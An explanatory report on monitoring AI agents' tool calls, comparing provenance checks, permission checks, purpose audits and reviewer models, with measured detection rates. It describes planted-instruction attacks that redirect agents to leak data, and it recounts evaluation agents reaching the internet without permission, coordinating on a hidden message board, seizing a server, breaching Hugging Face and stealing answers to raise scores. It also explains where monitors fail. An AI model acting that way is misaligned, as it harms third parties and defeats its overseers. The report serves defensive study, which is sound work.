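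Agent-Sentry records the value and source of every argument in a tool call, and whether the agent copied the value, derived it or made it up. The agent reports the source in extra fields that the monitor adds to each tool's inputs and removes before the tool runs. Since a hijacked agent could report the wrong source, the monitor also searches the original text for the value. Sequeira and colleagues say that such checks reduce the monitor's dependence on the agent's reports but do not remove it.

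Each action then goes through up to three checks:

1. A classifier looks at 17 features of the graph, such as the share of arguments from untrusted sources and which tools ran earlier. It estimates the probability that the action is malicious, without interpreting what any document means. The monitor allows the action if the estimate is below 0.33 and blocks it if the estimate is 0.66 or more.
2. If the estimate falls in between, the monitor consults a list of recipients, account numbers and similar values from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the action if the values are on the list and came from trusted sources.
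3. If the case is still unclear, a language model reads the user's request, the proposed action and short excerpts of the untrusted text, and decides whether to allow it.

In one of the tests, some users want to email a colleague called Lily. In another task, the user asks only to delete a calendar event, but an attacker plants an instruction to email Lily. A simple list of approved addresses would either include Lily and allow the attack, or exclude her and block legitimate emails. Agent-Sentry's first two checks cannot determine whether the email is legitimate, because Lily's address came from an untrusted source. The language model then blocks the email because the user never asked to send one.

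Sequeira and colleagues tested the monitor on 3,299 benign runs and 2,081 successful attacks, from seven agents doing tasks such as banking, travel booking and shopping. They trained it on four-fifths of the runs and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth they held out. It blocked 96.8% of attacks and 3.6% of benign runs, and only 3.1% of its decisions needed the language model. The attacks reuse a set of 63 attacker goals, which limits their variety.

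The results were much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Sequeira and colleagues tested the trained monitor on the original tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two public benchmarks for planted instructions. It blocked 90.9% of attacks but also 35.6% of benign runs. A version with hand-designed rules in place of the classifier did better, blocking 95.0% of attacks and 20.9% of benign runs. The paper's abstract gives better figures for these benchmarks, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of benign runs allowed, but in that test the rules had already been exposed to every run.

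The monitor did about equally well however the attacker phrased the planted instruction, blocking between 90.8% and 92.3% of attacks across three styles. One would hope for this consistency from a method that depends mainly on the source of an instruction.

### A rule about payees

A much simpler monitor can apply one rule about sources. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* compares two AgentDojo runs in which an agent reads an inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the money goes to an account that also appears in the past transactions. In the attacked run, the account number appears only in the text of an email. The rule flags any transfer to a payee who isn't in the sending account's earlier records. A similar rule for office work flags any email to someone who is in neither the user's directory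 nor their calendar.

Attackers may be able to falsify provenance records, so the researchers required that a payee or contact count as known only if the agent's own lookup returned it. Few of the systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed are reported to protect their records against tampering.

With this requirement in place, the researchers replayed recorded runs of GPT-4o. The payee rule flagged 403 of 576 successful attacks (70%) and 6 of 25 benign runs (24%). The email rule flagged 203 of 518 successful attacks (39%) and 5 of 46 benign runs (11%). Because the benign runs were so few, the true share of them flagged could be anywhere from about 12% to 43% for the payee rule and 5% to 23% for the email rule.

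At the measured rates, 1,000 honest banking tasks would produce about 240 false alarms, and 1,000 honest office tasks would produce about 109. These rates understate how often the rules flag legitimate payments and emails, because many of the benign runs included neither. Only 11 of the 25 benign banking runs included a payment, and the rule flagged 6 of them. Only 7 of the 46 benign office runs sent or shared anything, and the rule flagged 5. A clerk who asked the agent to make ten legitimate payments a day might therefore see five or six of them stopped.

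In the same data, the source adds little information once the monitor knows a payment is taking place. A cruder rule, flagging every payment, picks out 79.2% of the attacks and 44.0% of the benign runs, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. Checking the payee's history as well raises the ratio to 2.9, so the history multiplies the odds of an attack by only a further factor of about 1.6.

Agent-Sentry does much better on familiar work but not on unfamiliar work:

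| Monitor and test | Attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, familiar tasks | 96.8% | 3.6% | 27 |
| Agent-Sentry, unfamiliar tasks | 90.9% | 35.6% | 2.6 |
| Payee rule, banking | 70.0% | 24.0% | 2.9 |
| Email rule, office work | 39.2% | 10.9% | 3.6 |

In the earlier example of a million sessions a day with 10 harmful ones, about 1 alarm in 3,700 would be true with a likelihood ratio of 27, and about 1 in 34,000 with the payee rule. These monitors are therefore unsuitable for alerting a security team at that scale. They may still be useful for pausing an action until the user confirms it, since the user usually knows whether it is legitimate.

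### Agents have to act on what they read

False alarms are common partly because useful agents must act on text from outside the user's instructions. Someone who tells an agent to "pay the bill from bills.txt" wants it to take the account number from the file. Agent-Sentry blocked benign runs most often for its GitHub agent (8.2%) and shopping agent (6.3%), whose ordinary work depends on text such as bug reports and product listings.

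Strict separation is the clearest example of a defence that blocks legitimate work along with attacks. CaMeL, a defence from 2025, works out the expected steps from the user's request and holds the agent to them. When Sequeira and colleagues ran it on the AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, it blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of legitimate work. Li and colleagues tested CaMeL with three models, and each completed less than 4% of AgentDyn tasks.

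Sequeira and colleagues reply that the benchmarks exaggerate the problem. AgentDojo's users typically leave the agent to find the recipient, the amount and the reference in a file, whereas a real user would normally state at least one of them. This claim about real users sounds reasonable for payments, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. People may also leave more to agents as they come to trust them.

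A more promising approach lets the user's request override the label. PACE does this with two separate checks before each tool call. The first adds the proposed call to the provenance graph and looks for any path from untrusted text, or from secrets such as passwords, to an unsafe action. It cuts any path it finds, usually by blocking the call. The second turns the user's request into a set of permissions, with limits on things such as the resource, the arguments and the budget. It reads only the request, so a planted instruction cannot widen the permissions. In the version Li and colleagues tested, an action blocked by the first check can still go ahead if the permissions cover it.

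They also tested the two checks separately. On a sample of AgentDojo tasks with one model, the results were:

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path check only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Permission check only | 0% | 64.6% |
| Both | 0% | 65.2% |

The path check alone stopped every attack but also most of the useful work. The permission check stopped the attacks just as well while blocking much less of the useful work, and adding the path check to it made almost no difference. These results support the objection to blocking actions merely because they depend on untrusted text. Provenance is still useful, because the permission check also depends on identifying which text came from the user.

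With all its parts in use, PACE reduced task completion by at most three percentage points across the full benchmarks. Completion fell more on the AgentDyn sample, from 66.7% to 33.3%.

Permissions help less when the user tells the agent to act on whatever a document contains. If the user asks the agent to pay the bills in bills.txt, a permission that covers the real account number may also cover an attacker's. Agent-Sentry tries to address this by using a language model to check whether the number came from the file's ordinary content or from an instruction in it, such as "use this account instead". Sequeira and colleagues admit that this won't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks just like a real one. In both cases, the number comes from an invoice the user asked the agent to pay. The monitor needs other evidence, such as the account number the company already has for that supplier,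 but requiring a match would also block the first payment to every new supplier.

### ProvenanceGuard and honest mistakes

Provenance can also reveal that an agent has misunderstood its user. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built ProvenanceGuard for this purpose. It looks for evidence that supports each part of a proposed action, in the user's request, the tools' documentation and the results of earlier calls. It ignores tools that only read, and checks the others in three stages:

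1. **The tool.** A language model checks whether the tool suits the step that the agent says it is carrying out. If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends him money is the wrong one.
2. **The arguments.** The model looks for evidence for each value that should have a source. An amount of $300 would fail if the user said $30. An exact match isn't necessary, so $1,700 would pass if the user owed two months' rent at $850 a month. Text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt.
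3. **The interpretation.** The model checks whether the request allows more than one reasonable action. If the user says only to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay it or decline it, so it should ask. The model doesn't see the proposed action at this stage, which keeps it from simply defending the agent's choice.

ProvenanceGuard stops the action if any stage fails. It was compared with a simpler monitor, a language model that judges the action in one step, and the results were averaged over 11 models. On 148 runs in which the agent had mostly guessed at an unclear request, ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1% of the errors and the simpler monitor missed 44.3%. On 62 runs with a broader mix of errors, ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7% and the simpler monitor missed 32.4%.

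ProvenanceGuard also intervened in 14.5% of 34 runs in which the agent did nothing wrong, compared with 10.9% for the simpler monitor. The difference was not statistically significant, but 34 runs are too few to rule out a real increase. In a set of 326 runs in which the agent acted as the benchmark expected, ProvenanceGuard intervened in 13.0% and the simpler monitor in 31.2%. Some of those interventions may have been reasonable, because an agent can act as expected by correctly guessing what an unclear request meant.

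She and colleagues designed the system for honest errors, and it would defend poorly against planted instructions. It accepts the result of an earlier tool call as evidence no matter who wrote the text, so Dana's address would count as well supported because it appears in the attachment. The tool check relies on the agent's own plan, so it might also pass if the planted instruction had already changed that plan.

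### What the source cannot show

For the five Northfield exports, tracing the recipient's address would give these results:

| Explanation | Likely source of the address | Result of a check on sources |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's request | The user | Allowed |
| Employee's theft | The user | Allowed |
| Planted instruction | The attachment | Stopped |
| Aim nobody gave | The model, or something it has read | Uncertain |
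| Mistyped address | The user | Allowed |

Provenance can distinguish the user's requests from an outsider's, but it can't show whether the user is honest. Sequeira and colleagues explicitly assume that the user is trustworthy. The thief and the manager type the same request, so their exports have the same provenance graph and the likelihood ratio is 1. Checking the user's identity would not help either, since the thief is a real employee using their own account.

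ProvenanceGuard would also miss the manager's typo in the address, because the address the agent used would exactly match the one in the request. It could catch the typo if the agent had introduced it.

A trusted source can also supply the wrong value. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a user who asks the agent to send a summary to "my manager". The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory, perhaps because the directory is out of date. In 50 test cases like this, a monitor that checked only the source allowed all 50. A stricter monitor, which required every value to appear word for word in the request, stopped all 50 but also rejected 16 of 50 benign tasks. The users in those 16 tasks had written things like "my manager" instead of an exact address.

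Ameur and colleagues avoided both problems with a hand-made directory that translates such phrases into addresses. Their system stopped all 50 wrong values and allowed all 50 benign tasks. However, it received a correct statement of what each user wanted, which a real monitor would have to infer. In a separate test on the addresses of online services, it stopped every attack but allowed only 14 of 30 benign requests.

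Attacks can also hide in free text. In a broader test of 200 attacks, 24 got past Ameur and colleagues' system, and all of them changed the content of something the user had authorised, such as the subject of an email or the text of a file. Agents are supposed to write such text themselves, often from documents they have read, so it normally includes outside material. A message can therefore go to the right person and still contain a fraudulent link or data that should have stayed inside the company.

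If the harmful aim arises in the agent itself, there is no outsider's instruction to find. A careless agent might send the file to an address that appears nowhere in its task, and a check like ProvenanceGuard's could stop it for lack of evidence. But an agent could also choose a recipient from the company directory, or put the data in a message the user asked it to send, and its sources would then look ordinary. Agent-Sentry would be especially vulnerable because it relies partly on the agent to report where each argument came from.

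## Can the assigned task justify the action?

A record of sources can show that the support manager asked for the Northfield export, but not whether anyone's work required it. A monitor can also compare the action with the agent's assigned task. An agent summarising a customer's ticket doesn't need to export 400 customer records, no matter whose words prompted the export, while an agent setting up a customer survey probably does.

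Privacy rules have long relied on this idea. American hospital staff may open a patient's record to treat the patient or send a bill, but not out of curiosity. Computer scientists have tried to define when an action serves a purpose, and to check this from hospital logs.

### Purpose as part of a plan

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, argue that an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose. In their example, a hospital doctor X-rays a patient and sends the record to a private practice the doctor owns, which has a new technique for finding bone damage in X-rays. The rules allow the doctor to send the record only for treatment, but the doctor also stands to profit from the referral.

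The auditor models the doctor's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe step-by-step choices with uncertain results. The model lists the possible states (such as "the X-ray is clear"), the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each new state. It also gives every action a score for how well it serves the purpose. Each step of delay multiplies a score by a discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1:

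```
value of a state = score of the chosen action + γ × average value of the next state
```

In the example, a diagnosis scores 12 and everything else scores 0. Nine X-rays in ten are clear enough for the doctor to diagnose at once. The others have to go to the private practice, whose test leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time. If γ is 0.9 (an illustrative figure), the doctor's options have these values for treatment:

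| X-ray | Diagnose at once | Send to the practice first | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 12 | 10.8 | 0 |
| Unclear | Not possible | 8.64 | 0 |

The best plan for treatment is to diagnose the clear X-rays and send the unclear ones. The auditor checks whether a best plan could have produced the log. If the doctor sent a clear X-ray, no best plan fits the log, so the doctor broke the rule. If the X-ray was unclear, the referral fits and the auditor finds nothing wrong. In both cases the doctor takes an X-ray, sends it and makes a diagnosis, so the auditor can only tell the cases apart from the context, which here is whether the X-ray was clear.

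Discounting lowers a plan's score when a needless step delays the diagnosis, but a needless step after the diagnosis doesn't affect the score. Tschantz and colleagues therefore also reject any plan that contains an action the doctor could drop without lowering the score. But they don't require an action to be necessary. If either a specialist or an MRI scan could settle the diagnosis, neither is necessary, but whichever the doctor chooses is still for treatment.

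An audit like this can prove that someone broke an "only for treatment" rule, but not that anyone obeyed it. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), explains that a doctor may do exactly the same things for different purposes, so an auditor can never be sure of the purpose behind them. A doctor who sends only unclear X-rays may be thinking only of the money. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability".

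They also say that a doctor who wanted only profit could follow the same plan as one who wanted only to treat patients. Their figures don't support this, because a referral earns the same profit whether or not the X-ray is clear. A doctor out for profit alone would therefore make referrals for clear X-rays too. The audit would catch those referrals, but not a doctor who takes the profit only when treatment provides an excuse.

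The definition matches how most people use the word "purpose". Tschantz and colleagues surveyed 187 people about a hospital employee who shares a patient's record with an outside specialist, under a rule that allows this only for treatment. When the employee planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the employee had obeyed the rule. When the employee planned only to cut costs but the treatment happened to work, 71% said the employee had broken it, and 24% disagreed.

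The definition is much harder to use in a real audit. The auditor has to model everything that affects the choice, and the calculations grow quickly. In a separate example about doctors reading patients' records, a model in which the doctor remembered only three steps had 16,250 states, and each audit took 4 to 70 minutes on a small laptop of the time.

The method also assumes that honest people plan perfectly. An inexperienced doctor who refers a patient with a clear X-ray for a needless test would count as a rule-breaker. AI agents also waste steps, such as by opening the wrong file, so a strict audit would flag a lot of honest work. The auditor could accept plans that are nearly as good as the best one, but this would also let some dishonest people pass the audit. With γ at 0.9, accepting plans within 10% of the best would be enough to allow the needless referral.

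The idea helps with Northfield even without the calculations. No sensible plan for summarising a ticket includes emailing customer records to a stranger, so the export that began with a planted instruction fails the test. But the thief told the agent to send those records to Dana, so that export fits the assigned task. To catch the thief, the monitor has to check whether the company's business calls for the export, using evidence other than the thief's request.

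### Looking for a recorded reason

Hospitals often have a record that explains why an employee opened a patient's file. They give staff access to far more files than their work requires, because refusing access in an emergency could be disastrous and staff often change departments. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) reasoned that the reason for most legitimate accesses is recorded elsewhere in the hospital's database. For example, if Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her file.

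An explanation has to form a path from the patient, through the database, to the employee who opened the file. For appointments, the database query has two conditions:

```
patient in the access log    = patient in the appointment
doctor in the appointment    = employee in the access log
```

This query finds every log entry in which the person who opened the file had an appointment with the patient. Without the last condition, it would return any access to the file of a patient who had an appointment with anybody, which doesn't explain why Dr Dave in particular opened it. Fabbri and LeFevre call such a query an explanation template. They wrote some by hand and built software that searches for paths that explain many accesses, so that an administrator only has to approve them.

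In a test on a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses to patient records by 12,000 employees, simple templates explained 90% of the accesses. An access counted as explained if an appointment, visit or document linked the patient to that employee, or if the employee had opened the same record before.

That last reason, repeat access, accounts for nearly all the explained accesses. The log contains only about 500,000 different pairs of employee and patient, so about 89% of accesses were repeats. Appointments, visits and documents explained only 11% of first accesses. Counting repeats as explained is also risky, because if a nosy employee opens a neighbour's file twice, the first look counts as the explanation for the second.

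Much of the difficulty was missing data. Appointments usually name the doctor but not the nurses who work with the doctor. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore grouped employees who tended to open the same patients' files, and let an appointment with one member explain an access by another. Radiologists and pharmacists seldom have appointments either, so the researchers added records of scans, lab tests and medications. They then tried the templates on first accesses from the last day of the week:

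| Link between patient and employee | First accesses explained |
|---|---|
| Direct, such as an appointment with this employee | 34% |
| Usually through two kinds of event, such as an appointment and a medication order | 51% |
| Through a colleague in the same group | 73% |

With groups included and repeat accesses counted, they could explain over 94% of all accesses that day. If that day was typical, the other 6% would be up to about 39,000 accesses, far too many to investigate.

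A team of nurses who help with intravenous lines had the most unexplained accesses, followed by anaesthesiology, health information management, and the paging and information service. The nurses work all over the hospital, and the data did not record why each one had treated a patient, so many of the unexplained accesses were probably ordinary work. Fabbri and LeFevre couldn't check individual cases because the hospital had anonymized the data.

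Looser templates also explain accesses that they shouldn't. To measure this, the researchers mixed in fake accesses that paired random employees with random patients. Precision, here the share of explained accesses that were real, was about 93% with a basic set of records. It fell to 66%, or about one fake access for every two real ones, when they added the scans, tests and medications. Real snooping is probably harder to spot than these random pairings, since people tend to be curious about patients they come across at work.

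A recorded reason can also help sort alarms. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* covers 8 million accesses from one week in a large system. Five simple clinical reasons could explain 16% to 43% of the high-risk accesses. An auditor could set those aside and review the rest, though some people with a clinical reason might also have been snooping.

A monitor that has to approve an agent's next command may have to decide before the evidence that would justify the command has been recorded. Fabbri, who later founded an auditing company, told Healthcare IT News that a doctor may see a patient and not write the note until 24 hours later (*Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*). An auditor can wait for that note because the audit happens after the action.

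In the Northfield case, a company could look for a similar path, in which these customers closed a ticket this month, a survey covers such customers, and Northfield is the survey firm. This could separate the manager from the thief and catch the mistyped address, because neither the thief's friend nor the competitor has a contract. But the company would need to keep its contracts where the monitor can read them, and a thief whose friend works at the real survey firm would still pass the check.

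### Checking an agent's actions against the request

Few companies have records as complete as a hospital's, so most monitors for AI agents start from the user's request. The permission check in PACE works this way, as does the last step in Agent-Sentry. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, proposes a general specification for systems that check each action before it runs. It divides actions into four groups:

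- **Forbidden:** always blocked, such as deleting a production database.
- **Allowed unless the context conflicts with the request:** for example, sending email, which the system should stop if the agent has just read customers' personal data and the user never asked to share it.
- **Blocked unless the context supports it:** deleting records, for example, which is fine if the user said "clean up my test data".
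- **Deferred:** the context doesn't settle the matter, so the system suspends the action until it has more information. Errico's example is an agent that changes credentials outside the usual maintenance window.

Blocking forbidden actions needs no judgement, but the other groups depend on how well the monitor interprets the request. Errico describes reading customer data and then immediately emailing it outside the company as a breach that can't be detected from either step alone. The Northfield manager asked for exactly this sequence, so even a longer list of actions would not have shown whether it was legitimate without the request.

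Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of such a reviewer. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user to approve each risky command, and users approved nearly all of them. In auto mode, a second model, the reviewer, decides instead. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only tools and edits to files inside the user's project skip this review. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites, go to the reviewer.

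The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic withholds the results from the reviewer because they may contain planted instructions, and separate software scans them before the agent reads them. The reviewer first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, the same model reviews the action again and reasons before deciding.

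The reviewer's instructions treat everything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The reviewer should block this because the job might belong to someone else. It should also block an agent that gets a login error and starts searching the computer for other credentials. The agent may only be trying to finish its work, but the user gave it no permission to use those credentials.

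Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other combinations of information. When the reviewer saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The user's messages therefore seem to help mainly by preventing false alarms. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went too far.

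Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes further tests. In one, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. In another, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review* summarises an outside stress test of an earlier version of auto mode. The test used 128 variations on four jobs, such as cleaning up old branches of code, which differed in how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do.

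| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | – | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% | – |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| 1,053 dangerous commands in the paid study | 11% | – |
| Apollo's attacks, before and after improvements | 12%, then 7% | – |
| Outside stress test (253 actions) | 81% | 19.8% |

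The paid testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands, far more than the reviewer missed. They did worse as the session went on, and after 50 or more prompts they caught only about 5%. But they weren't working on their own projects, and might have taken more care if they had something to lose.

The system performed very differently in the stress test. It blocked 19.0% of dangerous actions and 19.8% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.96, so a block was no evidence of danger. BestHub's figures imply that 51 of the 115 dangerous actions it missed were never reviewed, which partly explains the result. But among the actions it did examine, the reviewer still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

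The requests were probably the main difference. Anthropic's 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so each was bad enough for a person to notice. The stress test's requests were often deliberately vague, and a language model, with some human checking, judged which actions were dangerous. When a user says only "clean up the old branches", reasonable people may disagree about which branches the user meant.

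Anthropic's analysis of the 17% supports this. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions to fix this, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

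More context did help. After Apollo's first attacks, Anthropic mainly gave the reviewer facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public or private. In a new set of attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the updated reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version would have missed, but missed about 2% of the ones the earlier version would have caught.

False alarms do less harm here than in a security centre because a blocked agent usually finds another way to proceed or asks the user for permission. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 100 reviewed calls would have a one-in-three chance of at least one false block if errors were independent. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

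Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature called auto-review. According to an August 2026 report by OpenAI, a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and blocks risky ones or asks the user about them. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic paid to compare the two products, made 720 attempts to hijack each model with planted instructions. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with auto-review, a reduction of about 70%.

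No attack succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against them with no reviewer, so the comparison is better evidence about the models than about the reviewers. OpenAI had also released a newer version of auto-review before Anthropic published the results. The figures don't include a rate of false alarms on ordinary work.

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is too eager, it makes an honest mistake, someone has hijacked it, or it has a goal of its own. The reviewer blocks the action in each case, so it doesn't have to work out which reason applies. A dishonest user isn't on the list, so a clear request from the Northfield thief would count as authorisation. Anthropic has since added "hard denies", which stop an agent in auto mode from sending code or secrets outside even if the user asks. A similar rule at the support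 company would stop both the thief's export and the manager's.

### Who supplied the reason?

Honest and dishonest agents can both write "the user approved this earlier", so the sentence barely helps to tell them apart. Anthropic therefore keeps the agent's explanations from the reviewer. A hospital appointment is better evidence that a doctor had a legitimate reason to open a patient's file, because someone else usually made the appointment beforehand and for a purpose other than justifying the access.

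An instruction that appears to come from the user may have come from another agent. Claude Code can hand part of a job to a second agent, and the first agent's instructions then appear in the second agent's record as user messages. A reviewer that read only this record would conclude that the user had authorised all of them. Anthropic therefore has the reviewer check the instructions at the handover, when the reviewer can still compare them with what the user asked for.

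Records kept by a company can have the same weakness. If the support agent can open tickets, it may have written a ticket to send records to Northfield itself, and a dishonest employee could do the same. The contract with the survey firm is stronger evidence, provided that neither the employee nor the agent can edit the list of contractors. Fabbri and LeFevre's working groups are stronger evidence than a ticket but weaker than the contract. They are derived from the access log itself, so staff who regularly opened the same files without good reason could become a group.

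An independent reason still has to explain the particular action. An appointment on Tuesday explains why a doctor opened a patient's file that day, but not why the doctor copied the patient's address into a private email.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to a task the company had set, a test called ExploitGym that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Agents in such a test are supposed to attack their assigned targets, so activity that would alarm a security team elsewhere is normal.

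OpenAI's report gives this sequence of events:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports a port sweep, a search for open connections on a network. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
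| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of an internal software server. They take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents from the evaluations compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI leads responders to ExploitGym |
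| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |

On 27 June, the responders correctly identified the source of the port sweep, but that didn't show that the hacking test called for it. Fabbri and LeFevre would not accept "Alice had an appointment with somebody" as a reason for Dr Dave to open her file, and "a hacking test was running" is a similar explanation. The responders had also found that agents were using the software server, which was there to supply software packages, as a message board and a route through the network.

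OpenAI doesn't say why the on-call staff let the run continue, so the nature of the test may not have been the deciding reason. It does say that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research also assessed the models' behaviour and planned to publish a separate report.

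ExploitGym is supposed to measure whether a model can develop an attack itself, but the agents aimed for the right answer and looked for solutions online. This made the task an even poorer guide to whether their actions were justified. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. If a problem is impossible for an agent, stealing the answer may be the best way to get a high score. A monitor that checked only whether an action helped to complete the task would have approved the theft. The monitor also needs to know the task's limits, such as which computers the agent may touch.

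Hugging Face used language models to sort its security alerts and detected the break-in through connections between several signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When its staff tried to analyse the attacker's commands with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the analysis. The staff used a model on their own computers instead. Their task was legitimate, but an attacker could have claimed the same one.

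OpenAI did not run auto-review on the evaluations. It later tried the reviewer on records of some of the runs, and reports that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI chose those runs because it already knew they were harmful. In a hacking test, a reviewer might also flag most of the permitted actions, and OpenAI gives no figure for those.

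In June the run continued despite the uncertainty, but OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alarms. Its new monitors, which also read the agents' reasoning, can page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that a flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Whether the rule would have stopped the June run depends on what counts as a false flag. If responders only have to show that the activity came from an approved test, they could have cleared the alarm well within 30 minutes and let the run continue. If they have to show that the test called for a port sweep and a message board, they would have had to pause the run. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. With such a list, responders could no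 longer dismiss the alarm just because they knew which test the agent belonged to.

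## Do a longer history and the agent's reasoning help?

Most of the checks so far judge one action at a time, but some harm shows only when a monitor looks at several actions together. Suppose 10% of the support company's honest sessions read customer records and 10% send email outside the company, independently of each other, so 1% do both. Suppose 10% of harmful sessions also do each of these things, but always together, and the rest do harm in some other way. With these invented figures, the likelihood ratios are:

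```
reads customer records:   10% / 10% = 1
sends email outside:      10% / 10% = 1
does both:                10% / 1%  = 10
```

Reading the whole trajectory gives a monitor a ratio of 10 from the combination of the two steps, even though neither step is informative when judged separately. That is useful but far from proof, since the manager's honest export also combines them.

Language models often get worse at recognising harmful work as the history grows. A longer history wouldn't hurt an ideal monitor, which would ignore whatever it didn't need.

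### Inferring intent from harmless-looking steps

*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, a paper by Chen, Joshi and colleagues for a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested whether monitors could recognise a harmful plan from steps that each seemed harmless. The test used 50 agent tasks in eight categories, including disinformation, fraud and harassment. The agents' own refusals gave little protection. GPT-4o's refusal rate, for example, fell from 50% to 10% when the tasks arrived as separate steps.

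The monitors were leading general-purpose models of the time, with no special training for the job. They could tell malicious from benign intent with up to 86% accuracy, and could also describe the user's goal. If a monitor were right on 86% of malicious cases and 86% of benign ones, its alarms would have a likelihood ratio of about 6. In the earlier example of a million sessions a day with 10 harmful ones, it would raise about 9 true alarms and 140,000 false ones each day.

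The monitors were much less accurate on the steps than on the harmful instruction itself. Their accuracy also dropped sharply when the series included unrelated harmless steps, which is a serious weakness because most of an agent's steps are harmless. Neither simple changes to the instructions nor combining several models reliably helped.

Chen and colleagues also found that more capable models were not always better monitors. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found a clearer trend, in which more capable monitors caught more hidden work. But more capable agents were also better at hiding work from a given monitor, so a company that upgrades both its agent and its monitor may gain little.

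### When the record gets long

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested the effect of length. They started with records of a banking agent that goes through a user's emails, works out how much she owes each friend and pays them. They added unrelated email and file searches to produce records ranging from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000 (a token is a word or part of a word). Then they inserted one of four violations:

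- a payment to an address that is one letter off, much like the mistyped address in the Northfield case
- a payment to the wrong person for a role, such as "Logistics Lead"
- three payments of $3,100 in place of a single prohibited payment of $9,500
- a payment from a budget category that the user had ruled out

Each malicious record had a benign twin without the violation. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families, rated how suspicious each record was on a scale from 1 to 5. The main measure was the suspicion gap:

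```
suspicion gap = mean score of malicious records − mean score of benign records
```

Yang and colleagues report that above 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave benign records higher scores than malicious ones, which they call paranoia. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main example, the gap was close to zero above 50,000 tokens, so the more general finding is that monitors lost the ability to tell the records apart, not that they consistently scored them in the wrong order. Length doesn't fully explain the failures, because Sonnet 4.5 was poor at spotting the wrong person and the forbidden category even in short records.

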